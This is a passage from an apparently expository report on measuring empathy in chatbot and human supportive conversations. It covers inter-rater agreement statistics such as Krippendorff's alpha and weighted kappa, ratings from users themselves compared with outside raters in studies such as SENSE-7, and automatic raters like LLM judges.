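All of these instruments produce absolute scores, which depend on how strict the rater is. Suppose a strict rater gives the plain, correct reply 2 out of 5 and the warm, correct reply 3, while a lenient rater gives them 4 and 5. Their scores for each reply differ by two points, but both rate the warm reply as more empathetic. If researchers had asked them only to choose the more empathetic reply, the difference in strictness would not have affected the results.

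A choice between two replies does not show whether either is good, because the chosen one may only be less cold than the other. It also requires two replies to the same message. A developer can easily generate alternatives with a chatbot, but a transcript of two people talking contains only one reply at each point. The number of choices needed to compare every pair also grows quickly, from 6 for 4 replies to 190 for 20.

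Asking raters to choose between replies doesn't separate empathy from accuracy either. If asked which reply is more empathetic, many raters would presumably pick a warm reply that is wrong over a plain one that is correct. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to score the dangerous advice higher.

### Combining the scores

Researchers who want one number for a conversation may have to combine scores across questions, raters and turns, and each step can hide something.

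Sharma and colleagues add up the three EPITOME scores for a reply. A total of 2 could mean one strong exploration, or a weak emotional reaction with a weak interpretation. These two kinds of reply may affect people differently. In 235,000 TalkLife exchanges labelled by the researchers' model, replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes from the people seeking help than replies with none, but 47% more answers. Strong emotional reactions and interpretations were associated with more likes.

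Combining ratings can hide a minority view. If three raters rate a turn 1, 4 and 4, the mean is 3 and the median is 4. The rater who gave it 1 may have been careless, or the only one to notice that the message was patronising.

Averaging across turns can hide a bad message altogether. Suppose a chatbot writes ten turns in each of two conversations:

| Conversation | Turn scores | Mean | Lowest score |
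|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| B | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.7 | 3 |

The means are identical, but the seventh turn in conversation A might be "You're overreacting", sent just after the user admitted to being frightened, and the user might remember little else. The problem is worse in longer conversations. Ten more turns that each scored 4 would raise conversation A's mean to 3.85, although the message would be just as hurtful.

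Using the lowest score instead would expose that turn, but it is sensitive to rating mistakes. If each turn has a 5% chance of receiving a low score by accident, a 10-turn conversation has a 40% chance of containing at least one and a 20-turn conversation has a 64% chance, so longer conversations would look worse even if they were no less empathetic. It is safer to average the raters' scores for each turn, then report the lowest average and the share of turns below some threshold alongside the overall mean.

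Researchers also need a rule for averaging turns marked "NA". If four turns score 4 and six are "NA", the mean is 4 when researchers leave out the six, but 2.2 when they count each as 1. Leaving them out fits the meaning of the label, but then a conversation can get a high mean from very few scorable turns.

Researchers can avoid combining the ratings of individual turns by asking for one judgement of the whole conversation, as Concannon and Tomalin do with their scale. The rater can then decide that one cruel message outweighs nine kind ones. But the score does not show which message was cruel, and Concannon and Tomalin suggest developing a companion scale for individual turns.

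## How far do raters agree, and what does disagreement mean?

If one crowdworker gives a turn an empathy score of 2 and another gives it a 5, the average of 3.5 may not reflect what anyone thinks. Before combining such scores, researchers usually measure how much their raters disagree.

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often raters give identical scores, but this treats 4 and 5 as no closer than 1 and 5, and it includes matches that happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa address both problems.

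### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores for the same turn. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the collection, regardless of turn. Shuffling the scores among the turns would produce roughly this much observed disagreement.

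Suppose two raters score four turns from 1 to 5:

| Turn | Rater A | Rater B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the observed disagreement is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The eight scores form 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, so the expected disagreement is 96 ÷ 28 = 3.43. Alpha is 1 − (1.5 ÷ 3.43) = 0.56.

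If the raters score four turns of a warmer conversation as (4,5), (4,4), (5,4) and (5,3), the gaps are the same as before, so the observed disagreement is still 1.5. But the eight scores are now closer together. The squared differences of the 28 pairs add up to 28, so the expected disagreement is 1 and alpha is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The raters are no further apart in the second conversation, but the turns are more alike. Alpha is low when raters' differences are large compared with the differences between turns, so it can be low because the raters are poor or because there is little to tell apart. A chatbot that nearly always scores 4 or 5 could produce a low alpha even with careful raters. For the same reason, a lower alpha in one collection than in another doesn't prove that its raters were worse. (An alpha from four turns would also be very unstable, so real studies need many more.)

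The same problem arises when one answer is rare. In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which generated artificial counselling sessions, experts ranked the sessions on several qualities and reached an alpha of about 0.70 on most of them. For safety, the researchers reported percentage agreement instead, because unsafe sessions were too rare for alpha to be reliable. But percentage agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each call 5% of sessions unsafe at random would agree on about 90% of them.

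### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa applies the same idea to exactly two raters. The version that Kumar and colleagues use also penalizes disagreements by their squared difference. To estimate chance disagreement, a researcher pairs each of rater A's scores with each of rater B's, so the estimate reflects each rater's scoring habits. For the first conversation, the 16 pairings have an average squared difference of 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 3.5 = 0.57, almost the same as alpha. Alpha can also handle any number of raters and missing scores.

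Alpha and kappa both count differences in leniency as disagreement. If rater A scores four turns 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the raters rank the turns identically and their scores correlate perfectly, but alpha and kappa are both only 0.71.

### Agreement in Empathic Conversations

Three crowdworkers rated each turn of the chats about distressing news that Omitaomu and colleagues collected. Alpha was lowest for empathy:

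| Aspect of the turn | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.274 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.335 |
| Strength of emotion | 0.389 |
| Positive or negative emotion | 0.442 |

These figures are low partly because the researchers calculated alpha separately for each conversation and then averaged the results. When every turn in a conversation is about equally empathetic, the expected disagreement is small, which lowers alpha. The two invented conversations above have an average alpha of 0.03, but pooling their eight turns and calculating alpha once gives 0.48 from the same scores. Omitaomu and colleagues' overall figure, 0.492, is higher than any of the four averages, and they explain the difference in the same way. They also found that ratings were less consistent in conversations with extremely low empathy.

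Narrow ranges may not fully explain why agreement was lowest for empathy, since they affect all four aspects to some degree. Careless crowdworkers probably don't fully explain it either, because trained research assistants showed the same trend.

Omitaomu and colleagues also report that alpha rises above 0.7 for every aspect after they switch to a "macro" calculation, presumably one that pools the conversations, and delete ratings far from the others for the same turn. In a footnote, they call this common practice "alpha hacking" and leave users of the data to decide whether to do it.

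The filter comes from Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020), in *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*. They had four crowdworkers rate how appropriate each of 900 replies was, then removed each reply's outlying scores. This deleted 895 of the 3,600 ratings, about a quarter, and raised alpha from 0.431 to 0.815.

Such an increase proves little, because deleting outlying scores can produce high agreement even from random ratings. If three workers scored every turn from 1 to 5 at random, without reading it, their alpha would be about 0. If a researcher then deleted the score furthest from the other two on each turn, the average squared difference between the remaining two would fall to 0.62. The scores would still vary widely from turn to turn, so the expected disagreement would be 3.66 and alpha would be 0.83. This rule is harsher than the one Zhao and colleagues used, since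 it deletes a third of the scores.

Deleting outliers can still be a sensible way to estimate the typical score, much like taking a median. But the new alpha shouldn't be presented as evidence that the raters were reliable, because the filter removes minority views as well as accidental clicks. It is safer to exclude careless workers on evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as failing a simple question about the text, and to report alpha before any filtering.

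Researchers often treat an alpha above 0.8 as satisfactory and one above 0.667 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Omitaomu and colleagues cite Craggs and Wood, who argue that no threshold suits every task. That seems right, because an alpha of 0.274 may be good enough for comparing two chatbots' averages over hundreds of replies but is a poor basis for telling a developer that a particular reply went wrong.

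### How many raters would be enough?

Averaging several ratings makes a score more stable, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between turns instead of from the raters. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If we treat 0.274 as the reliability of one rater, real differences between turns account for 0.274 of the variation in scores, and rater error accounts for the other 0.726. Averaging three raters keeps the real differences but cuts the error to a third, or 0.242. The reliability of the average is then 0.274 ÷ (0.274 + 0.242) = 0.53. If two separate panels of three rated the same turns, their average scores would therefore correlate at about 0.53.

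A researcher would need about eleven raters to reach 0.8, since ten give 0.79 and eleven give 0.81. Eleven empathy ratings for every turn of the 500 conversations would cost between $1,375 and $5,500 at the rates Omitaomu and colleagues paid.

The calculation assumes that all raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If most of them overrate flowery language, the average will overrate it too, however many raters the researcher hires. The calculation also assumes that alpha is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability. The figure of 0.274 measures how well raters distinguish turns within a conversation, so it is probably too low for comparing turns across the whole collection. If the figure for the whole collection were 0.5, four raters would be enough.

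### Experts and crowdworkers on the same conversations

Low agreement among crowdworkers might mean that they lack skill or that the task is hard for anyone. Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) had experts and crowdworkers answer the same questions about the same conversations, and also tested language models as raters.

The researchers took 200 conversations, 50 from each of four collections. Three of the collections were EmpatheticDialogues, EPITOME and the one behind Yin and colleagues' items. From each of these three, they drew ten conversations from the quarter that crowdworkers had scored highest, ten from the lowest quarter and thirty from the middle. The fourth was their own Lend an Ear pilot, in which people spent four minutes supporting a partner who described a problem at work. Each collection had its own set of questions, with 21 questions across the four.

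Three experts, all co-authors of the study, independently answered every question, giving 1,050 ratings each. Two are senior communications professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They received only a brief overview of the questions, so Kumar and colleagues regard their agreement as a lower limit on what experts could achieve. Trained coders using a different coding scheme for supportive conversations have reached an alpha of 0.73.

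The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. The table compares agreement between experts with agreement between the crowd's average score and the experts' median score:

| What raters judged | Collection | Between experts (median of three pairs) | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Yin and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 |
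| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging the other person to say more | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Understanding of feelings | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrase | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 |

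Across all 21 questions, the median kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of the values it lists.) Kappa exceeded the experts' median of 0.58 on only one question, which was about emotional reactions.

Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. That alone would lower kappa, even if both groups ranked the conversations in the same order. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give writers credit for meaning well instead of judging what they wrote.

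Some disagreements went beyond how generously raters scored. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed this way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought the remark validated the person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more.

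Still, crowdworkers aren't at fault every time they disagree with experts. A writer in an EPITOME conversation told a lonely person, "I reconnected with an old friend." The crowdworker counted this as a strong interpretation, while the experts found only a weak one, in the words "Being alone is difficult". EPITOME's rules count describing a similar experience as a strong interpretation, and its crowdworkers had trained on those rules, so the crowdworker may have followed instructions that the experts never studied. EPITOME also has only one crowd rating per conversation, so there are no other ratings to offset one person's mistake.

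Lay readers can recognise good replies under other conditions. In their experiment on teaching people to write more empathetic messages, Kumar and colleagues found that participants reliably judged that replies meeting the expert criteria expressed more empathy. A group's average judgement can be correct even when its members' individual scores are unreliable.

### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

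Experts agreed well on explorations (0.76) and poorly on interpretations (0.29), although both come from EPITOME and were rated on the same 50 conversations. Kumar and colleagues explain that raters can see a question or advice in the text, but to rate understanding they must guess what the writer grasped or how the recipient would take it.

Anyone can check that none of the invented replies about the mother's blood pressure tablets asks a question and that all of them give advice. But raters have to judge whether "of course you want to spare her" shows understanding or is something the chatbot writes to everyone. They also need a standard for how much understanding is enough, and the experts seem to have had different ones. Agreement on interpretations was 0.62 for one pair of experts but only 0.26 and 0.29 for the other two pairs, which suggests that two experts shared a standard that the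 third didn't use.

However, the explanation doesn't fit all the results. Yin and colleagues had raters judge whether a reply would make the recipient feel understood or validated, which is an inference about another mind, yet the median kappas between experts were 0.60 and 0.65. Raters may find it easier to give an overall impression of a reply than to decide whether it meets a definition. The replies in that study may also have differed more in quality, which tends to raise kappa.

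An overall impression would also explain why scores on these items overlap heavily. The three EmpatheticDialogues questions overlap too, even though one is about fluency and another about staying on topic. Agreement between experts on six nearly identical items provides much less evidence than agreement on six distinct ones. Yin and colleagues' items make up nine of the 21 questions, and without them the median agreement between experts would fall from 0.58 to about 0.51.

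The measures of empathy that raters agree on may not be the most important ones to train on. If a developer rewarded only explorations because raters agree about them, the chatbot might respond to every worry by asking a question.

### Is disagreement error, or a difference between readers?

Many researchers treat disagreement as a fault in the measurement and try to remove it. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) used two annotators hired for about a month instead of crowdworkers, because empathy is subjective. The annotators trained on 200 patient queries in three rounds and met after each round to align their labels. Such meetings can clear up misunderstandings about the task, but they can also teach annotators to share the same taste, which would raise agreement without bringing their labels any closer to patients' reactions.

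Others argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, define an error as a label that someone gives for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. Better training or a clearer interface can reduce errors. They use "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from real ambiguity and from differences between people, and they think researchers should preserve it for its own sake. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. Those comparisons covered more than empathy, so the share could differ for empathy ratings.

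Both sides can find support in *EMPA* (2026), which tests chatbots' empathy with a range of fictional users. In a pilot, raters had to judge replies as if they were a particular character, such as an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. They disagreed widely, partly because they couldn't imagine being someone so unlike themselves and fell back on stereotypes, which is a flaw in the method. But *EMPA* also points out that the same reply can comfort one person and seem patronising to another. Training raters wouldn't remove that difference, because both people are right about their own reactions. The raters' standards also drifted over time, so the same rater might have scored the same reply differently at different times.

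Alpha cannot separate these causes. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for patterns in how people labelled the emotions in texts, including 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha for the Hemingway labels ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. Some of the disagreement arose because emotions overlap, and some because labellers drew the boundaries between them differently. Some was only apparent, because one of the three labellers had named an emotion in only 184 passages and left most of the others blank. In another collection of texts, Öhman and colleagues could separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength.

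Empathy researchers could check whether each rater's disagreements with the others follow a pattern. A rater who always scores a point lower is strict, and researchers can adjust for that. A rater who differs only on replies that begin "I'm so sorry to hear that" may dislike stock phrases. A rater who differs at random is probably guessing.

Raters can also give reasons for their scores. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people label whether one sentence followed from another and give a reason for each label, then judge whether the reasons were valid. In an empathy study, someone who gave the warm, correct reply a 1 might write that the opening sounds scripted. Other raters could accept that reason even if the opening didn't bother them. If the person had wrongly written that the chatbot refused to give any advice, the other raters could mark the score as a mistake.

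*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that tasks range from objective to subjective, and that researchers should treat disagreement between raters accordingly. Researchers measuring empathy have to decide how to do this for each rating question separately. Two raters can both be right when they disagree about whether a reply would make them feel cared for, but if they disagree about whether it contains a question, one of them is almost certainly wrong.

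### What to do with the labels

A researcher who regards disagreement as error will want one label per reply. They will average the scores or take a majority vote, and hire more raters where the result is unstable. This works well if raters disagreed only because they were inattentive.

If readers really differ, a single label loses information that a developer may need. Suppose ten people score two replies from 1 to 5. All ten give the first reply a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both replies average 3, but the second will please half of its readers and upset the rest. Adding raters would only make the average more precise. A developer who kept all ten scores could train a model to predict the spread, then avoid the divisive reply when the user's tastes are unknown.

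Majority votes cause a similar problem for reward models, which learn from comparisons between replies. A common type converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a reader prefers the higher-scoring one. If six readers in ten prefer the warm reply, the difference that fits their votes is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. If nine in ten prefer it, the difference is about 2.2. If the data record only that the majority preferred the warm reply, training pushes the score difference up in both cases, as if every reader had agreed. Xu and colleagues warn that models trained this way get the same reward for a decisive choice whether people agreed or not. They want developers to release each rater's answers, although they accept that preserving them costs more.

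Training on the full spread of raters' labels does not improve every measure of performance. Öhman and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained this way gave probabilities closer to the spread of human judgements, but models trained on single labels could do better at assigning the right emotion categories.

The case for preserving disagreement is also much weaker when raters are judging facts. If four in ten raters think the warm but wrong reply gave the worried user good advice, their votes show how persuasive the reply was, but they don't make the advice any safer.

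## Do outside raters see what the person in the conversation sees?

The worried user knows things that an outsider reading the chat doesn't, such as what they hoped to hear, what mood they were in and what they left out. If they had already rung the surgery twice that morning and the receptionist had told them to wait a week, they might find "Ring her doctor or pharmacist today" useless, while an outsider would still see sensible, caring advice. To find out how much this matters, researchers need ratings from the people who had the conversations.

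### Ratings from the users themselves

Suh and colleagues collected such ratings for SENSE-7, a set of conversations between information workers and language models. They asked employees of a large technology company to each talk to a chatbot at least five times over about four weeks, whenever they wanted help. Of the 151 people who had at least one conversation, 109 had five or more and completed the final survey. Their 695 conversations make up the dataset. People who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, which would bias the ratings upward.

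The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four chatbots, all of them now old, and didn't say which. Two ran on GPT-4, one of them with extra instructions to be empathetic. Another ran on Llama 2, and the last on a version of GPT-3.5 that stored notes on what the user wanted.

Before each conversation, participants chose a topic, reported their mood and said how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). About 44% of conversations were about information tasks such as writing, 30% about personal issues and 26% about problems at work. After the chat, participants rated every reply for overall empathy and on seven dimensions, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), with the option to mark "N/A". They then rated the whole conversation on the same dimensions.

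| Dimension | What the user judges | A case from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Whether the chatbot recognised their feelings | Poor: it apologised for an overwhelming list of suggestions, then sent another list |
| Cognitive understanding | Whether it grasped their point of view and goals | Poor: a user had to correct it four times to get a detailed fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | Whether it responded suitably, including when to give advice | Poor: it kept pushing one solution while the user described feelings about their boss |
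| Prosocial expression | Whether it showed concern and a wish to help | Poor: it told someone heartbroken over suing their sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Whether it showed curiosity and attention | Good: it asked to see the priorities that the user wanted to summarise |
| Contextual understanding | Whether it considered their particular circumstances | Poor: it gave generic suggestions to someone who described possible depression |
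| Relational continuity | Whether it recalled and used earlier details | Good: it remembered that a user had been cutting their dog's walks short |

### What raised and lowered the ratings

Suh and colleagues counted a conversation as having a "poor" turn if the user rated any reply poor or very poor on any dimension. Conversations with a poor turn scored 0.66 points lower for overall empathy on the five-point scale than those without one, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics.

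Simple averaging would predict a drop smaller than 0.66. Users considered empathy relevant to 46% of replies, or about five per conversation, and changing one of five scores from 4 to 2 lowers the mean by 0.4. But some of these conversations may have had several poor replies, so the 0.66 drop may not come from just one. The direction of the effect is also uncertain because users rated the replies with hindsight. Someone whose chat ended badly might have marked down an earlier reply that hadn't bothered them at the time. Users then rated the whole conversation with the bad reply fresh in their minds.

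Reply length had no detectable effect, although the average ranged from 651 characters for the GPT-3.5 chatbot to 1,827 for Llama 2. The chatbots also differed in style, which could have hidden an effect of length. The GPT-4 chatbot with empathy instructions scored higher than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

Users wanted more empathy for personal issues (0.68 points more on the three-point scale) and problems at work (0.41 more) than for information tasks. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, divided the conversations into eight narrower tasks and found the same pattern, with much more demand for empathy in distressing situations than in learning a skill. But neither the topic, the amount of empathy users wanted, nor their mood beforehand significantly predicted how much empathy they perceived. The question about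 desired empathy may have been too crude, since it measured only how much empathy people wanted, not what kind.

Users who trusted AI more gave higher ratings, while those more interested in using it every day gave lower ones, perhaps because they expected more. Scores on two questionnaires about users' own empathy made no detectable difference. Everything the researchers measured explained 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Allowing each user their own baseline raised this to 50%, so users differed in ways the intake survey did not capture.

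Some of the users' comments show what an outsider would miss. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot took this to be about adopting a child. The participant had meant adopting a kind but firm leadership style, and faulted the chatbot for not asking. The same person marked replies down for not offering videos they had never asked for. An outsider might have skipped over a routine disclaimer that some examples were simplified, but it pleased another participant because it suggested that the chatbot had considered the request from several angles.

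Comments were optional, so these cases do not show how common such hidden expectations were. A language model that read the transcripts only partly reproduced the users' scores, but SENSE-7 has no ratings from human outsiders. Comparing users' ratings directly with those of human outsiders requires a dataset that contains both.

### Seven dimensions or one impression?

Suh and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.961 for the 2,324 replies in SENSE-7 that users rated on all seven dimensions. Cronbach's alpha measures whether answers to several questions rise and fall together. It can't be compared with the 0.274 for empathy in Empathic Conversations, which is Krippendorff's alpha and measures whether different raters agree about the same text.

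Suppose two users rate the same two replies. One gives the first reply a 5 and the second a 1 on every dimension, and the other does the reverse. Cronbach's alpha is 1, although the users disagree completely. SENSE-7 cannot measure agreement between users because each conversation had only one user.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of several raters' average, can also be applied to the average of several questions. With seven questions, an alpha of 0.961 implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between pairs of dimensions, since 7 × 0.78 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.78) = 0.96. Ratings of whole conversations were nearly as consistent, with an alpha of 0.94, which Suh and colleagues say may point to a single underlying construct.

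The alpha is consistent with three explanations. Users may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every question. They may have been tired and clicked the same number seven times. Or a chatbot that recognises feelings may also be better at remembering details, in which case the scores would rise together because the abilities are related.

Users did sometimes distinguish between the dimensions, rating 8.4% of these replies good on one and poor on another. The calculation also leaves out replies where a user marked some dimensions "N/A", which is another way of telling them apart. And dimensions that correlate strongly can still have different averages. For whole conversations, response appropriateness averaged 4.13 and relational continuity 3.83. A developer could reasonably use the average of the seven dimensions to measure the user's overall impression, but should be cautious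 about treating a small gap between two dimensions in one conversation as evidence of a specific problem.

### Perceived empathy and satisfaction

Shayegani and colleagues analysed the 672 conversations that could be made anonymous, partly to guide the training of more empathetic models. Users' average empathy rating for a conversation correlated at 0.64 with their satisfaction. More empathetic chatbots may make users more satisfied, but the correlation could also arise in several other ways.

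The same person gave both ratings in the same sitting. If one user tends to choose 5 for everything and another tends to choose 3, their conversations will produce a positive correlation even if empathy has no effect on satisfaction. Getting the help they needed could also raise both of a user's scores, because they may then remember the chatbot as understanding. The two measures also overlap, since response appropriateness includes giving suitable advice or solutions, which is much of what makes a user satisfied.

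SENSE-7 offers a better test because it used random assignment. If users were also more satisfied with the chatbot given empathy instructions than with plain GPT-4, that would be evidence that the instructions caused the difference. But the instructions might have worked by getting the chatbot to ask better questions rather than by making it seem more caring.

A satisfied user may also have received bad advice. One participant in SENSE-7 said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful", but users can lower their ratings only for mistakes they notice. The worried user who received the warm but incorrect reply about the blood pressure tablets might report both high empathy and high satisfaction.

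### Conversation partners and outsiders

Empathic Conversations, the collection of chats about distressing news, includes ratings from the conversation partners and from outsiders. Omitaomu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between the partners' ratings and the outsiders' ratings of individual turns.

Part of the gap probably comes from unreliable ratings. Random error in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them. To estimate the correlation without that error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If we use the earlier reliability estimate of 0.53 for the average of three outside raters and assume 0.5 for the partners' ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.13 ÷ √(0.53 × 0.5) = 0.25, which is still low. Partners' ratings also clustered towards the top of the scale, which leaves less variation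 for the outsiders' ratings to predict.

The two groups also answered different questions, since partners judged each other's empathy in general and outsiders judged only empathy for the victims in the news. So the low correlation is weak evidence that outsiders misread how partners felt.

But the difference in questions cannot explain everything. The writers' own reports were also about their feelings towards the people in the news, yet those reports did not correlate significantly with the outsiders' turn ratings.

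Workers who scored higher on openness to experience received higher empathy ratings from their partners but lower ones from outsiders. The partners may have responded to something the outsiders' question did not cover, such as a worker's interest in what the partner said.

The text did contain clues to the partners' impressions. How often someone used pronouns correlated at 0.468 with their partner's rating of them, much more strongly than the outsiders' judgements did. Omitaomu and colleagues link this to workers who could relate the news to their own lives. Outsiders might therefore predict partners' ratings better if they answered the same question as the partners.

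### The people who asked for support

In Yin and colleagues' data, recipients and outsiders answered almost the same questions. According to Kumar and colleagues, 501 people described a complex personal situation in a voice recording, then received a written reply from another person or a chatbot. Each recipient rated the reply, and two to four crowdworkers later rated it too.

Kumar and colleagues compared how 50 replies written by people were rated by the recipients who had asked for support, by crowdworkers, and by three communication experts. All three groups answered the six questions about how the reply made, or would make, the recipient feel. The crowdworkers had agreed poorly with the experts, but they agreed with the recipients more than the experts did. Across the six questions, the median weighted kappa with recipients was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

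However, recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, and crowdworkers were also more generous than experts. Because weighted kappa counts strictness as disagreement, this alone could bring crowdworkers closer to recipients, as these invented scores show:

| Rater | Scores for four replies | Weighted kappa with recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5, 6, 7, 6 | |
| Crowdworkers | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0.50 |
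| Experts | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 0.10 |

Crowdworkers and experts could both rank the replies exactly as the recipients do, even if crowdworkers scored them one point lower than recipients did and experts three points lower. A similar difference in strictness could explain much of the crowdworkers' advantage. Correlations would help show whether crowdworkers were also better at picking out the replies recipients preferred.

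Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their scores to be polite. If so, their agreement would be partly artificial. But if a recipient really felt understood, a high score is the correct measure of perceived empathy, even if the reply broke the experts' rules and an expert would give it a 3.

Recipients can also react to who or what they think wrote a message. Yin and colleagues found that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. An outside rater who does not know what the recipient believed about the source will miss this effect.

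Even outside raters who read the same text differ widely. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, a 2026 study of written advice, differences between raters accounted for 31.0% of the variation in emotional empathy scores in one experiment, while differences between texts accounted for only 10.9%. If those shares applied to recipients, even a perfect estimate of a text's average score would correlate at only about 0.33 (the square root of 0.109) with one recipient's score. Adding outside raters gives a better estimate of the average, but the recipient's score may still differ from it.

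### What it costs to ask the user

Asking users for a rating after every reply would record their impression before they forgot it, but it would also interrupt them. A user who has just described a frightening week and then has to score the response on seven scales may lose the thread or write something different next. The chatbot would respond to that different message, so collecting ratings could change the rest of the conversation.

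Suh and colleagues avoided this by waiting until the end, but users then rated each reply knowing how the rest of the conversation had gone. The method was also laborious. After a chat of 5 to 10 minutes, users had to give each reply one overall label and seven others, or 80 labels for an average conversation of 10 turns. They marked empathy as not applicable ("N/A") for more than half of the replies. Many of those replies may have been purely factual, but some users may have chosen "N/A" because it was quicker.

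Asking people about empathy can also change what they look for. Participants read definitions of the seven dimensions before each conversation. One said they had first imagined an empathetic chatbot as one that says things like "wow that sounds really hard". After reading the definitions and having their first conversation, they wanted more empathy, but of a subtler kind, where the chatbot adapted its answers and asked questions at the right times. This participant's later ratings may therefore reflect a standard they learned from the study, which ordinary users would not share.

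Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some users to see the definitions and rate every turn, while the rest give only one rating at the end. If the two groups' final ratings differed, the procedure would be the likely cause. To reduce fatigue, researchers could ask about two randomly chosen replies per conversation, which would cut the 80 labels to 16. This would give useful averages across many conversations, but it could easily miss the one reply that upset a user.

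## Can a language model do the rating?

Asking users to rate every reply is slow and can change the conversation, and hiring enough crowdworkers to get stable scores is expensive. A program could score millions of replies cheaply, so a developer could compare dozens of versions of a chatbot or train one on the scores. But a program can only be checked against human ratings, and outsiders, experts and users often disagree.

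### Three kinds of automatic rater

To build a trained rater, researchers fine-tune a small language model on texts that people have rated. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns these into either a score or a probability for each label. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) built a classifier with five levels of empathy, numbered 0 to 4. To get a single score, they average the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and divide by 4. If levels 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.70.

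An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. Researchers give a general-purpose language model the text, a scale and instructions, and it writes a score. In Shi and colleagues' prompt, 1 means blunt, detached or invalidating and 5 means highly compassionate and emotionally precise. The prompt also includes an instruction not to confuse empathy with correctness or safety. A judge that followed it should score the two warm replies about the mother's blood pressure tablets about equally, although one is dangerous. That is appropriate for measuring perceived empathy, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of overall quality.

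SocioT Warmth uses neither ratings nor instructions. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, use GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable a text is after different opening phrases:

warmth = log(average probability with warm phrases ÷ average probability with cold phrases)

The warm phrases are "The friend said" and the same phrase with "lover", "mentor" or "idol" in place of "friend". The cold ones use "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator". A text that is 10% more probable after the warm phrases than after the cold ones scores about 0.10, the natural logarithm of 1.1. The calculation covers only the first 300 characters of the text. Replies in SENSE-7, the collection of chats that users rated themselves, averaged 1,369 characters, so SocioT Warmth would leave out nearly four-fifths of a typical reply.

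Cheng and colleagues designed the metric to study human-like tone, not empathy. Four students familiar with the project labeled texts as warm or cold, and the texts they labeled warm had higher average scores on the metric. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) later used the metric to measure how warm its models had become during fine-tuning.

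### Predicting outsiders' ratings

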